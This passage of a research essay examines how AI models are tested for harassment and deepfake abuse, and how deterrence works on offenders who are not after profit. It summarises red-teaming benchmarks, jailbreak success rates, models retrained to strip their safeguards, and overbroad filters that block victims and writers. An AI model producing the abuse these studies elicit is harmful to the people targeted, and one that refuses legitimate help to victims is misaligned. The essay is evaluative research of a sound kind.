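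Their most direct evidence comes from three generations of Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models. The developer, Stability AI, trained the first generation on web images that included pornography. It filtered out adult content for the second, then apparently went back to using it for the next, called SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues searched for three sexual terms on Civitai, a site where people share models and pictures:

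| Generation | Adult content in the training data | Search results |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | Included | More than 179,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Filtered out | 128 |
| SDXL | Apparently included | At least 300,000 |

This is strong evidence that people hardly used the filtered model for sexual images. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may not be the only reason, because the models differed in other ways and users may have had other preferences. One user they quote complained that the second generation was also poor at imitating celebrities and artists.

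It is much weaker evidence that the filter reduced abuse. The searches counted all sexual images, including pictures of people who don't exist. Anyone who disliked the second generation could also keep using the first, as we'd expect from the substitute argument. Committed users have made an effort to keep their tools. When Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, members of the deepfake community saved more than 5,000 of the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face.

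The substitute argument therefore seems right about committed users but doubtful about casual ones. A developer who relies on it needs to know what share of likely offenders are committed. The developer can't work that out from the number of free models online, because those models aren't a practical substitute for a boy who has never heard of Civitai.

### Is the concept at fault, or the way people measure it?

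Defenders of uplift can reply that a proper definition already includes cost and scale. A good example is Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study of nine types of cyberattack. They calculate the expected harm per year by multiplying four quantities:

**number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success**

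Uplift can affect any of these. Murray and colleagues use "efficacy uplift" for an increase in the chance of success and "volume uplift" for an increase in the number of attacks, including attacks by people who wouldn't have tried before. In the first row of the table above, efficacy uplift is about 1 and volume uplift is 20, so their method would detect an effect that a study of success rates would miss.

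Others also define uplift broadly. CSIS wants evaluations to measure changes in speed, scale, reliability, concealment and the expertise required, and even OpenAI's "net new" criterion mentions scale and cost. Murray and colleagues' results suggest that this breadth matters for ordinary cybercrime too, because none of the four quantities consistently drove the increase in risk across their nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues warn against using their exact numbers for decisions, because the method is new and the estimates are rough.

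The reply is mostly right, but it uses "uplift" more broadly than usual. The word usually means an increase in what people can do. If it also includes new offenders, it is close to what Kapoor and colleagues mean by marginal risk. Researchers can use the word that way, but if a company reports "no significant uplift", most readers won't know whether it considered the number of offenders.

The larger problem is measurement. Most of the nine evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues list scored the quality of a plan or an answer. OpenAI's study also recorded how long the tasks took and how difficult people found them, which gives some indication of effort. None of the listed measures concerns how many people would attempt the harm without a researcher's invitation. This is partly because researchers usually ask a different question. Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift as the advantage that a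 "determined user" gains from a model, which assumes that the user will make the attempt.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests a way to measure harms that need little skill, although its subject is biology. It argues that uplift "is not well defined" on its own and should be defined from an explicit account of the risk, including the actor's motivations and resources. It also recommends studying how AI changes people's behavior, rather than testing only whether uplift occurred. The obvious outcome to measure for a novice who wants to make a pathogen is whether the experiment works, while for a bored fifteen-year-old it is whether he makes the picture at all.

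Success rates are also much easier to estimate than the number of offenders, which gives researchers a practical reason to prefer them. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change one ransomware scenario. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about the chance that each step would succeed. Language models given the same task matched the experts fairly well on probabilities, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

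Part of this difference is mathematical, because a probability can't exceed 1 and a number of attackers can. Estimating how many pupils would find a fake nude funny enough to make one is probably even harder than estimating the number of ransomware attackers, because ransomware gangs are businesses and researchers know something about their costs and income. Murray and colleagues also express harm in dollars, so applying their method to sexual deepfakes would require another measure of harm.

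A rough estimate of participation may still be better than none. Without one, treating a study's result as a measure of risk means assuming that the number of offenders will stay the same.

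## How is harassment tested for now, and what would a better test measure?

Researchers' tests of AI models for harassment are simpler than their tests for weapons and hacking. They usually give a model a list of abusive requests and count how many it refuses. This shows whether the model's safeguards recognise open abuse, but not how many people would make such a request, whether a refusal would stop them, or what would happen to the victim.

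A better test would begin with a likely offender, such as an angry former partner or a bored teenager. The UK government already has a test for fraud that begins this way, and testers could adapt much of its design to harassment.

### Harassment in the standard tests

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Its 510 harmful requests cover seven categories, including harassment and bullying, cybercrime, and chemical and biological weapons. The researchers used these requests to compare 18 ways of getting round models' safeguards. On average, the methods worked about equally often in each category.

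HarmBench counts a clear attempt as a success for the attacker, even if the result is useless. For example, a model that writes a faulty program for recording someone's keystrokes still counts, because the aim is to measure the model's safeguards separately from its skill. This suits harassment well, since an offender needs little skill.

The choice of requests suits harassment less well. Mazeika and colleagues made sure that a significant portion of the requests asked for something a search engine couldn't easily provide. One of the researchers searched Google for 20 requests of this kind and found answers to none, compared with about half of the requests in two older benchmarks. But insulting a former girlfriend doesn't require information that is hard to find. They also removed or changed requests that people often make for innocent reasons, which avoids penalising models for answering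 those requests but leaves out a lot of realistic harassment. A man who asks for help writing to a woman who has stopped answering him may want to apologise, or he may have already sent her dozens of messages that week.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) tested AI agents on 110 harmful tasks, ten in each of 11 categories, including harassment, hate, sexual content and self-harm. The agents had to use imitation tools, such as a fake email service, so nobody received the messages. The benchmark scored how much of each task an agent completed as well as whether it refused, because an agent can accept a task and then do it badly. GPT-4o, for instance, sometimes started a task and then sent a respectful message instead of a derogatory one. With only ten basic harassment tasks, the benchmark can give just a rough idea of how an agent handles harassment.

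AI companies also forbid harassment in their rules for users. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* lists 314 risks named in eight government policies and 16 company policies. It groups the company policies into 13 sets, all of which mention harassment. It divides harassment into 11 kinds, including bullying, humiliation, trolling and doxxing, but no company named more than six. Only Stability AI, which develops image models, specifically prohibited nudity without consent.

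Twelve of the 13 sets also had rules against "celebrating suffering". The examples are belittling victims of violence, denying the Holocaust and glorifying acts of war. These rules restrict what a text expresses. Someone could easily use a chatbot to torment a stranger for fun without breaking them, because the messages might not celebrate anything.

The AIR researchers left out the frameworks that companies use to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, because they wanted to compare what companies forbid users to do. Harassment is prominent in the rules for users, but the release frameworks mostly exclude it by covering only very severe harms. Developers may still report harassment results in system cards, the documents they publish about new models and their safety tests. A typical result is the share of abusive requests that a model handled safely, which has much the same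 strengths and weaknesses as a refusal rate.

### What a refusal rate does and doesn't show

A refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines, is easy to measure and can reveal large differences between products. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) report the closest existing test of how chatbots respond to a spiteful ex-partner. In December 2025 they asked six chatbots to write short messages justifying digital abuse, such as tracking a woman or sharing sexual images of her. They gave each chatbot 1,600 prompts that varied the abuse, whether the victim had ever consented, how strongly she resisted, and her relationship to the user, such as wife, former partner or stranger.

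Mistral Small refused none of the prompts, and DeepSeek Chat, Qwen 3 Next and Gemini 3 Flash each refused fewer than 1%. ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 97%. Differences this large matter because someone refused by one chatbot can try another in a minute.

But a high overall refusal rate can hide a lower rate for some victims. Claude complied with 30 of the 320 requests about a wife or live-in partner, or 9%, and with one of the 320 about a stranger. ChatGPT complied with 15% and 3%. To test whether the relationship caused the difference, Lyu and colleagues wrote 300 pairs of prompts that were identical except for the description of the victim. When the victim was described as an intimate partner, ChatGPT complied 4.4 times as often and Claude 10.8 times as often. Most of the pairs were based on kinds of request that had worked before, so these ratios show that the relationship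 matters but don't measure how often real users would get help.

The safeguards were weakest for the victims an abuser can most easily reach, which Lyu and colleagues compare with the long legal history of treating violence at home as a private matter. Part of the explanation may be simpler. Most of Claude's failures concerned monitoring, and many couples agree to share their locations, so a message about tracking a wife may resemble ordinary text more than one about tracking a stranger does. They also suggest that harmful and legitimate messages between partners may be close together in the training data.

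The figures also depend on what counts as a refusal. Most of Claude's failures began with a warning that the behavior was wrong and then justified it anyway. Lyu and colleagues counted these as failures, which seems right because the user can delete the warning. If they had counted only answers without a warning as failures, Claude's failure rate would have been 0.7% instead of 3.4%.

A model's refusal rate also depends on which tasks it is given. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85% of the tasks in AgentHarm but only about 58% of the directly harmful requests in *SafeArena* (2025), a test of agents that use websites. A company could therefore improve its model's score by choosing more blatant requests.

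A refusal rate also doesn't measure how the answers affect people. The chatbots produced the kinds of excuses that Sykes and Matza described, but Lyu and colleagues didn't test whether the messages changed anyone's behavior.

### A simulated harasser and a simulated victim

Most of these tests use one request at a time, but harassment often continues for weeks. *Echoes of Human Malice in Agents* (Padhi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the Online Harassment Agentic Benchmark, in which one AI agent plays a harasser and another plays the victim for up to ten turns. Another AI model checks the harasser's messages for eight kinds of abuse, including insults, threats and sexual harassment. A conversation counts as a successful attack if at least one of the first five turns contains abuse.

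The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now well out of date, before and after retraining them on abusive conversations. In some tests, they also added earlier abuse to the model's memory or told it to plan its replies.

| Model | Conversations containing abuse | Turns refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 57–64% | 11–13% |
| Llama, retrained | 96–97% | 1–1.4% |
| Gemini, original | 39% to over 99% | 8–26% |
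| Gemini, retrained | 95–99% | 5–6% |

The original Gemini's safeguards prevented some abuse but failed under other conditions. When the model had just a role and a goal, 39% of its conversations contained abuse, and retraining raised this to 99%. In their summary, Padhi and colleagues compare the original and retrained models in only one other setup, where the figures were 98.46% and 99.33%, which makes the safeguards look useless.

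Testers also shouldn't rely on refusals alone, because an agent can refuse once and send a threat on the next turn. Gemini refused 25% of the time when given just a role and a goal, and 26% when the researchers told it to reason step by step, but the share of conversations containing abuse rose from 39% to 81%.

The original Llama insulted the victim in 44–51% of conversations. It attacked her race, culture or sexuality in 8–9% and sexually harassed her in about 0.5%. Padhi and colleagues suggest that developers have concentrated on preventing sexual and racial abuse and done less to prevent ordinary insults. After retraining, attacks on race, culture or sexuality rose to 25–41%, which fits this explanation.

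This explanation fits the figures for sexual harassment less well. Retraining removed most of Llama's safeguards, but sexual harassment still appeared in only about 1% of conversations. If the safeguards had been the main thing preventing it, we would expect a much bigger rise. The scenarios and the retraining data may have contained little of it.

The definition of success counts one insult the same as a sustained attack, but Padhi and colleagues also report results for each turn. In one setup, the original Llama was insulting in 41% of first turns but only 13% of fifth turns, while the retrained version rose from 42% to 68%. Whether the insults continue matters more to a victim than whether the first one appeared.

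Simulated victims let researchers repeat a scenario thousands of times without hurting anyone. But a simulated victim can't be frightened, and it can't tell a teacher, move house or go to the police. In some setups the researchers also told it to look for ways to avoid or appease the harasser, so an agent that gave in may just have been following instructions. The simulations are better evidence of how a model behaves as a harasser than of how people respond to one.

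Another weakness is the automated judge that decided which messages were abusive. The main results depend on it, but Padhi and colleagues don't report how often people agreed with it. They do report that three people agreed with an AI judge 69–80% of the time when rating the made-up conversations used as raw material, for instance on whether they were realistic. The people also tended to find the harassment more severe than the AI judge did.

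### The British test for fraud

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) describes a test that begins with the crime. Mai, Gausen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, chose three common crimes: romance scams, impersonating a company's boss, and identity theft. For each, they imagined a criminal with technical skills, one without, and an organised group.

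They then divided each crime into six stages, from planning it to reaching more victims, and wrote two prompts for each stage, one openly criminal and one that disguised the same request as research or creative work. Police and policy officials checked the scenarios and helped write two six-point scales. One measured how close a response came to material a criminal could use immediately, and the other measured how much better the information was than a web search would provide.

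The researchers collected more than 20,000 responses from 14 models. On the first scale, 88.5% scored one or two points, meaning that the model refused or gave only generic information. On the second, 67.5% scored that low. Only 5.6% of all responses were ready to use or better, compared with 22.5% of responses from models retrained to remove their safeguards. One of the retrained models supplied false backstories for a romance scam but still advised the scammer to be "authentic and honest".

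The models' answers hardly varied with the criminal's skill. They almost always refused openly criminal requests about identity theft, which were more technical, but gave slightly more help with scams that involved manipulating people. Mai and colleagues think this is because the line between acceptable and harmful requests is less clear when the subject is social. If that's right, harassment is probably even harder for models to recognise, because nearly all of it is social.

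The test has some limits that would matter more for harassment. The prompts were fixed, so the imaginary criminal asked the next question whether or not the model had refused the last one. Experts estimated, rather than measured, what a web search would provide. The test also covered only text, and the AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* warns that AI-made images, audio and video may help fraudsters more or less than text does.

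### A similar test for an ex-partner and a teenager

A harassment version could still work through a whole offence with several kinds of offender. It should vary the offender's relationship to the victim more than the offender's skill, since the relationship changed the chatbots' answers a great deal and skill changed them very little in the fraud test. The scales would also need replacing, because a mild insult and a threat that makes someone move house are both ready to use as soon as the model writes them, so both could score four out of six.

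The test would need to specify five things for each offender. The entries below are guesses that research would have to check:

| What to specify | A spiteful former partner | A bored teenager |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Anger at one person and a wish to make her respond | A laugh from friends |
| Effort saved | Hours of writing messages and thinking of new ways to hurt her | An evening spent making a picture |
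| Persistence after a refusal | High: he rewords the request, tries another chatbot or returns the next day | Low, unless a friend recommends another tool |
| Harm to the victim | Fear, contact she can't stop, perhaps the loss of her home or job | Humiliation, missed school, copies she can't get back |
| Incidence after release | Reports from domestic abuse services, police and platforms | Reports from schools and anonymous surveys of pupils |

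Motive affects what the offender tells the model. Mai and colleagues disguised requests for help with fraud as security research, but an angry man is more likely to say that his girlfriend cheated on him, and a teenager may say that everyone will know it's a joke. The test should record whether the model challenges the story, ignores it or encourages the user, because even a refusal may do harm if it begins by agreeing that the girlfriend deserved it.

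Measuring **effort saved** requires comparing people with and without the tool. Buckels and colleagues showed how by making some students complete a tedious task before they could blast a stranger with noise. A similar experiment could let adult volunteers choose whether to send an unkind comment to a stranger who, unknown to them, doesn't exist. Half would have to write the comment themselves, and the others could press a button to have AI write it. The main result would be the share of people in each group who sent one, which the usual uplift study doesn't measure.

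Such an experiment would need far more people than the noise experiment did. If 4% of volunteers sent a comment without the tool and 8% did with it, researchers would need about 550 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The result would apply to mild unkindness between strangers and would be of little use for understanding stalking, but it could show whether convenience brings in people who would otherwise not have bothered.

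How much protection a refusal provides depends on how persistent the offender is. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of refusing each attempt, regardless of earlier attempts. Out of 1,000 teenagers who give up after one refusal, 100 get what they want. Out of 1,000 former partners who try up to ten times, about 650 do, even though the refusal rate is the same for both groups.

Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from refusals and change their requests. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) found that agents completed substantially more of a harmful task when a simulated user kept adapting over several turns than when the user asked once. But the researchers chose how persistent the simulated user was, so the study doesn't show when real people give up. A company could study that by checking its own records for how many users stop after a first refusal,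 how many try again, and how many of those succeed, though it couldn't tell who had left for another chatbot.

**Harm to the victim** needs a scale written by people who know what harassment does. Police officers were a sensible choice for fraud, but domestic abuse workers, teachers and victims would be better judges of harassment. They could score whether a response reveals where the victim lives, uses private facts about her, helps an offender get round a block, or draws in other people. They could judge all of this from made-up cases, without anyone having to relive a real one.

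**Incidence after release** is the only one of the five that shows whether abuse has increased. Companies often release a feature in some countries before others, which allows a comparison. Suppose reports of abuse rise from 20 to 50 per million users where the feature is available, and from 20 to 25 where it isn't. The feature then probably accounts for about 25 of the 30 extra reports per million in the first group. Reports are incomplete and sometimes distorted, so anonymous surveys would be a useful check.

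A company shouldn't release a feature it expects to be harmful just to count the victims. But if it releases the feature anyway, a plan to count them would at least let it notice a problem in the first week.

### What testers can't safely make or score

Some of the most important tests are hard to run lawfully. In both Britain and the United States, turning a real child's photo into a sexual image can be a serious crime, even if done only to test a model. In November 2025 the British government announced plans to let approved AI developers and child protection charities test models for such material. Text is usually easier to test lawfully, because harassment laws mostly concern what people do to others, and writing a cruel message in a laboratory harms nobody. This may be one reason researchers know more about cruel messages than about fake nudes.

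Testing with images of adults raises both ethical and legal problems. Testers can work with consenting adults, or they can check whether a tool accepts the request and stop before it makes a picture. The second method is safer, but it can't show how convincing the picture would have been. That limitation matters fairly little for fake nudes, because many tools can already make convincing ones.

Researchers also have to decide what to publish. Lyu and colleagues withheld the chatbots' messages so that abusers couldn't reuse them, and Mai and colleagues share their prompts only with verified researchers. Both decisions are reasonable, but they make it harder for outsiders to check the scoring. Letting a few independent researchers inspect the material in confidence would help.

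Distress is difficult to score even when the material is legal. "I like your new curtains" is a pleasant message from a neighbour. If a man sends it to his former wife after she has moved house to get away from him, it may terrify her. An automated judge that sees only the sentence would call it harmless. People with experience of abuse would judge better, but they would probably disagree with one another about how much a message would hurt a particular person.

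Testers could avoid some of this difficulty by recording what victims do as well as how they feel. They can use surveys to find out whether someone missed school, changed her phone number or called the police. These aren't perfect measures of suffering either, because a girl may go to school every day and be miserable there. But they let testers compare different years and products, which they can't do with a single expert's opinion of one message.

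### Filters that block victims, comedians and novelists

A model could get a perfect refusal rate by refusing everything, but it would then be useless to a woman who pastes in her former partner's threats and asks whether to call the police. It would also refuse to help a novelist writing about a controlling husband or a comedian mocking a government minister.

Lyu and colleagues added a short preamble to the prompts saying that a European law on violence against women applied and that supporting such abuse was harmful. All six chatbots, including one that had previously refused nothing, then refused nearly every request. But all the requests were abusive, so the experiment can't show whether the preamble would also have stopped the chatbots from helping victims or writers. AgentHarm has a better check, which pairs each harmful task with a harmless one on the same subject. The agents almost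 never refused the harmless versions.

Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, tested how well chatbots answer victims' questions. They took questions about spying, stolen accounts and other abuse from research interviews and online forums, and put them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots designed for survivors of partner abuse, Ruth and Aimee. None of the chatbots declined to answer, but experts found 86% of the 268 answers they checked were inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe. In several answers, for instance, the chatbots recommended software that hides a user's internet address, which does nothing about spyware already on a phone.

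In this test, bad advice was a much bigger problem for victims than refusal. However, the prompts for GPT-4o and Claude described the user as a victim of abuse who wanted safe solutions. A frightened person might just ask how somebody could track her phone, and a strict filter could block her question because a stalker might ask the same one. The models are also old, so newer ones may refuse more or give better advice.

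The chatbots also made the opposite mistake. Some of the forum questions seemed to come from abusers, including one about which spyware works on a recent iPhone. All four chatbots could help with such questions, and Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of them. Prakash and colleagues labelled these questions only as potentially hostile, because a woman who suspects her husband has bought spyware might ask the same thing.

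Most people who ask about stalking aren't stalkers, so even an accurate filter could block mainly the wrong people. Suppose 1,000 people ask how to track a phone, and ten of them want to stalk someone. A filter that stops 90% of the stalkers and 5% of everyone else would block nine stalkers and about 50 other people. Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on what happens to the people it blocks. A novelist can rephrase her question and lose a few minutes, but a woman whose husband checks her phone may have only one chance to ask.

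A fair test would include the same question from a victim, an abuser and a writer, and report how often the model refused each. It should also check what the answers contain, because a response counted as a refusal can still help. For example, a model might decline to explain how to track a phone but tell a worried woman how to find a hidden tracker and whom to call, which is most of what she needs.

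## Do refusals, takedowns and punishment work on people who are not after profit?

People who abuse others for fun or out of anger still respond to obstacles and risks. The threat of a long prison sentence may do little to deter them if hardly anyone receives one. A refusal, a fee or a good chance of being identified may deter them much more, at least if they weren't very determined.

Criminologists have argued about this since the 1960s, mostly in relation to burglary, joyriding and drunken fights. There is less evidence on deepfakes, partly because the laws against them are new. One of the better older comparisons is the obscene phone call, which was anonymous, cheap to make and earned the caller no money.

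### Does the law punish the people it can deter least?

Chambliss brought the distinction between instrumental and expressive crime into the study of punishment. He concluded in 1967 that the law punishes most severely the people and crimes it is least able to deter, and least severely those it could deter best. For example, a man who kills in a rage may get the longest sentence available, but he is unlikely to be thinking about punishment at the time.

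Chambliss also considered how committed offenders were to crime as a way of life. He expected punishment to deter instrumental offences more than expressive ones, whatever the offender's commitment. Thomas and Williams kept the distinction between instrumental and expressive offences but redefined commitment as how much an act matters to someone compared with the alternatives, and how central it is to their self-image. They pointed out that most murderers aren't career criminals, but many are committed to using violence in certain situations.

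This gave them a different order, from the easiest to deter to the hardest:

1. Instrumental acts with low commitment, such as most white-collar crime
2. Expressive acts with low commitment
3. Instrumental acts with high commitment, such as professional crime
4. Expressive acts with high commitment, such as many murders and assaults

A pupil who fakes a nude of a classmate for a laugh probably belongs in the second group, which makes him easier to deter than a professional fraudster. A member of 764 whose reputation depends on cruelty would belong in the last group.

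Thomas and Williams had no data on commitment, so they tested only whether expressive offences were harder to deter. They took four earlier studies of the link between crime rates and the chance of imprisonment, ranked up to six offences by the strength of that link, and compared these rankings with their own ranking of expressiveness. The correlations were −.76, −.64, −.64 and −.04. A correlation of −1 would mean that the more expressive an offence was, the weaker the link, without exception. Three of the results fit the theory, and Thomas and Williams suspected that the statistics in the remaining study were at fault.

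This is weak support, because with only six offences, correlations of this size can easily arise by chance. The earlier studies also calculated the chance of imprisonment by dividing prison admissions by known offences, and the crime rate by dividing known offences by population. Both figures use the count of known offences, so an error in it pushes them in opposite directions, which can look like deterrence. The idea of commitment is more useful than the test, because it explains why two people with the same motive might respond differently to the same threat.

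### Crimes that are more fun because they are forbidden

Hayward (2007), in *Situational Crime Prevention and its Discontents*, criticised situational crime prevention, which tries to make crimes harder or riskier by changing the surroundings, typically with measures such as better locks and security cameras. The approach draws on rational choice theory, in which offenders weigh the likely benefits and drawbacks of a crime. Hayward accepted that it works well against many kinds of theft, but thought it offered limited protection against expressive crimes such as drunken assaults, hoax calls to the emergency services and "happy slapping", in which someone attacks a stranger while a friend films it.

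Hayward cites a study of alcohol and anger whose author suggested that rational choice might explain only "cool-headed" behaviour. Hayward also argues that consumer culture teaches people to want new sensations immediately, so a punishment that might come next year has little influence on them. Some preventive measures may even add to the excitement. Joyriders often treat speed cameras as a challenge, and some graffiti artists admit that signs meant to keep them out attract them.

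Hayward drew on the sociologist Jack Katz, whose book *Seductions of Crime* (1988) describes crime as offenders experience it. In *The Seductions of Crime*, a Los Angeles Times profile, Katz says that the threat of being caught is an essential part of the "sneaky thrills" of shoplifting and vandalism. He also argues that career robbers care so much about looking dangerous that prison doesn't deter them. Police arrested one of them for another robbery after he had started using a wheelchair.

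Someone who makes a revenge deepfake may believe he is punishing a wrong, and so may not think that a warning about abuse applies to him. In Katz's account of domestic killings, the killer often feels humiliated and believes he is defending what is right. Eugene, the Australian man who put fake nudes of his former boyfriend on dating apps, similarly thought his victim deserved it.

If Hayward is right, some users will treat a chatbot's refusal as a puzzle and enjoy finding a way round it. But Hayward only gives examples of people who are attracted by deterrents and doesn't estimate how many there are. A speed camera can amuse a few joyriders and still slow most drivers. The pupil also enjoyed making his friends laugh, and arguing with a chatbot for an hour would have spoiled some of the fun.

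### Do angry and reckless people weigh costs?

Farrell (2010), in *Situational Crime Prevention and Its Discontents*, replied in the same journal that situational prevention applies to expressive and irrational crimes in many ways, and argued that such crimes fit readily into a theory of choice. A person who wants something foolish can still be put off by the effort of getting it. For example, a bar that uses plastic glasses keeps angry customers from using broken glass as a weapon, even if they are just as angry.

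Hayward had discussed similar measures, such as smaller glasses and cheaper soft drinks, but thought policymakers should instead ask why drinking and violence go together. Farrell was more interested in what reduces crime, and concluded that cultural criminology "seems to offer little, if anything, useful" for that purpose. In *A response to Farrell*, Hayward (2012) rejected this conclusion but said the reply was not an outright attack on situational prevention. So by then both accepted that changing the situation can prevent some crime. They disagreed about how well it works when the crime is exciting, and whether preventing such a crime requires understanding the excitement.

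Research on young offenders mostly supports Farrell. In *Can Rational Choice Be Considered a General Theory of Crime?*, Loughran, Wilson and colleagues (2016) followed 1,354 adolescents from poorer families who had committed property crimes as well as expressive ones, which the researchers defined as violence and drug offences. When the adolescents' views of what they stood to gain or lose from crime changed, their offending changed as rational choice theory predicts. The researchers controlled for lasting differences between people, so the result isn't just due to cautious people committing fewer crimes.

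The result counts against the idea that young people who commit expressive crimes are too reckless to consider the consequences. It doesn't show that these crimes are as easy to deter as theft, and selling or using drugs isn't much like humiliating a classmate.

Deterrence may work on callous people too. *Revisiting the generality of rational choice theory* (2020) examined 1,307 serious juvenile offenders and found that those with more psychopathic traits were more strongly motivated by the rewards of crime, but also more strongly deterred by the risks they perceived. This fits the noise experiment by Buckels and colleagues, in which tedious work seemed to deter the more psychopathic students but not the more sadistic ones.

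Both studies of young offenders measured perceived risk. This matters for new laws because a pupil who has never heard of a law against fake nudes can't be deterred by it, however severe it is.

### The obscene phone call

For most of the twentieth century, someone who made an obscene phone call could be fairly sure nobody would identify him. Customers reported 52,334 abusive calls to the American Bell telephone system in October 1967, and only 78, about one in 670, led to convictions.

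With odds like these, longer sentences add very little. If every conviction brought a year in prison, the expected punishment for a reported call would be about half a day, and doubling the sentence would raise it to about a day. Convicting one caller in 50 would raise it to about a week with the sentence still at a year. In the early 1970s, Thomas and Williams already noted that research tended to treat the certainty of punishment as the main concern.

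In the late 1980s, the telephone company in New Jersey introduced two services that made callers easier to identify. Caller ID displayed the caller's number, and Call Trace recorded the number of the last call for the authorities. *Deterring Obscene Phone Callers* (Clarke, 1990) compared 57 areas that had both services with 155 that had neither. Between the summers of 1988 and 1989, the number of complaints on which the company took action fell by about 25% in areas with the services and by about 4% in areas without them.

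Only about 15% of the complaints concerned obscene calls. The others were mostly about threats, harassment, and callers who hung up. The mix was similar in both kinds of area, so the services seem to have affected all these types of call about equally.

The company had tried Caller ID earlier in one county. Fewer than 1% of customers there subscribed in the first six months, but complaints that required a tracing device fell by a third. If the risk deterred callers, it must have been because any phone might display their number, since hardly any did. Clarke worried that the effect would fade once callers learned the real odds, as the breathalyser's effect on drunk driving had in Britain. The later results suggest that novelty wasn't the whole explanation.

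Callers might also have switched to calling people without Caller ID. During the trial, demand for tracing devices in the rest of New Jersey rose by more than 50%, which could be a sign of this. But when the services spread to more areas, complaints elsewhere fell slightly.

The main weakness is that Clarke counted the company's cases, not the calls. Customers used Call Trace 23,728 times in October 1989, and some may have dealt with a caller themselves by telling him they had his number. That would reduce the company's caseload without necessarily reducing first calls. Clarke recommended surveying customers in both kinds of area to find out. AI companies have the same problem, because a drop in reported abuse could mean that abuse has fallen or that victims have stopped reporting it.

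Before these services existed, once the police had found a caller, a warning was often enough to stop him. This suggests that losing anonymity may deter a harasser more than punishment does. But anonymity also protects people. Critics of Caller ID warned that it could reveal the phone number of a women's refuge and put people off calling helplines. Requiring chatbot users to give their real names would make a stalker easier to trace, but a woman asking how to leave a violent husband would have to identify herself too.

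### Obstacles built into a product

In 1998 the European Union made engine immobilisers, which stop a car from starting without its key, compulsory in new cars. The Scottish Government's evidence review *What Works to Reduce Crime?* cites a Dutch study which found that immobilisers halved the rate of car theft between 1995 and 2008, even after accounting for thieves who switched to older cars.

Joyriders need a car they can start, even if they enjoy being chased by the police. The Dutch figure combines joyriding with theft for profit, so it doesn't show how much joyriding fell. The review also mentions an argument that car theft is often a young man's first crime, and that making it harder may keep some young men from committing other crimes.

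The review found that security cameras have a more modest effect, mainly in car parks. Convicted offenders mostly said they didn't see cameras as a threat, especially when alcohol was involved. A camera deters a thief only if he thinks about it, and a rule in the terms of service works in much the same way. A model's refusal is more like an immobiliser, which works whether or not the thief thinks about it. Open image models without safeguards are like the older cars, but they don't wear out.

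A prompt to reconsider is a weaker obstacle because the user can dismiss it. In a randomised experiment, Twitter showed one to users when its software judged a post likely to be offensive. People who received these prompts posted about 6% fewer offensive tweets than people who didn't. The reduction was small, but it didn't require banning anyone or preventing anyone from posting. The prompt probably had most effect on people who had written something in a temper and didn't much mind changing it. It may not work as well on someone who has spent weeks planning to frighten a former partner.

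### What happens when a picture or a website disappears?

A takedown usually comes too late to spoil the pupil's joke, but it still matters a great deal to his classmate because fewer people will see the picture. A takedown may take more away from an offender who wants a lasting audience, such as someone building a reputation on a forum.

Platforms can use a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from an image, to recognise copies of it. This works fairly well for a real photo that somebody keeps reposting, but less well for a fake, because the offender can make another one with a different fingerprint in a few seconds.

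MrDeepFakes, a large forum for sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025. Its operators said that an essential service provider had permanently withdrawn and that they had lost data. The forum's traffic and uploads stopped, but we can't infer from this how much abuse stopped, because its members could go elsewhere.

To find out, researchers would need something like Clarke's comparison between areas. Suppose the forum had received 1,000 new videos a month, and uploads to its rivals rose from 500 to 800 after it closed. The total would have fallen from 1,500 to 800, so the closure would have prevented 700 videos a month even though some users moved. But if many users had moved to private chat groups instead, the count would exclude their videos and the closure would look more successful than it was.

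Hobbyists rescued models from Civitai that same month, which shows that committed users do move, but it doesn't show how many ordinary visitors follow them. Someone who wanted a picture of a colleague could still use nudify sites and never needed a forum devoted mainly to celebrities.

### Whom do the laws target?

Recent laws have different targets:

| Law | Main target | What it covers | What it may miss |
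|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Take It Down Act, 2025 | People who publish intimate images, and platforms | Real and fake images published without consent, which platforms must remove when a victim reports them | Fakes that nobody publishes, and copies the victim doesn't know about |
| U.S. Violence Against Women Act, as renewed in 2022 | People who disclose intimate images | Lawsuits for damages and legal fees | Offenders whom the victim can't identify |
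| UK offences | Users | Sharing sexual deepfakes and, since February 2026, making or requesting them | Users whom the police never identify |
| EU ban on nudify apps, December 2026 | Toolmakers | AI apps for making fake nudes, and AI-made child sexual abuse material | Models that people already have on their own computers |

The Take It Down Act targets both people who knowingly publish intimate images without consent and the platforms that host them, according to an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. In December 2025 the British government announced plans to ban nudify tools, which would extend its approach from users to toolmakers.

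It is too early to judge the EU ban, which began to apply on 2 December 2026. Even for the older laws, the number of convictions or removals wouldn't be enough to show that they work. Removals could rise because more people were making fakes or more victims knew how to report them. Surveys that asked the same questions before and after a law changed would be better evidence.

A ban can make selling fake nudes less profitable, but a law against making them has to deter someone who may only want a laugh and probably thinks the police will never find out. Such a law might still help if pupils hear about it beforehand, because it is harder to call something just a joke after a teacher has explained that it is a crime.

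### Is the model developer the best place to intervene?

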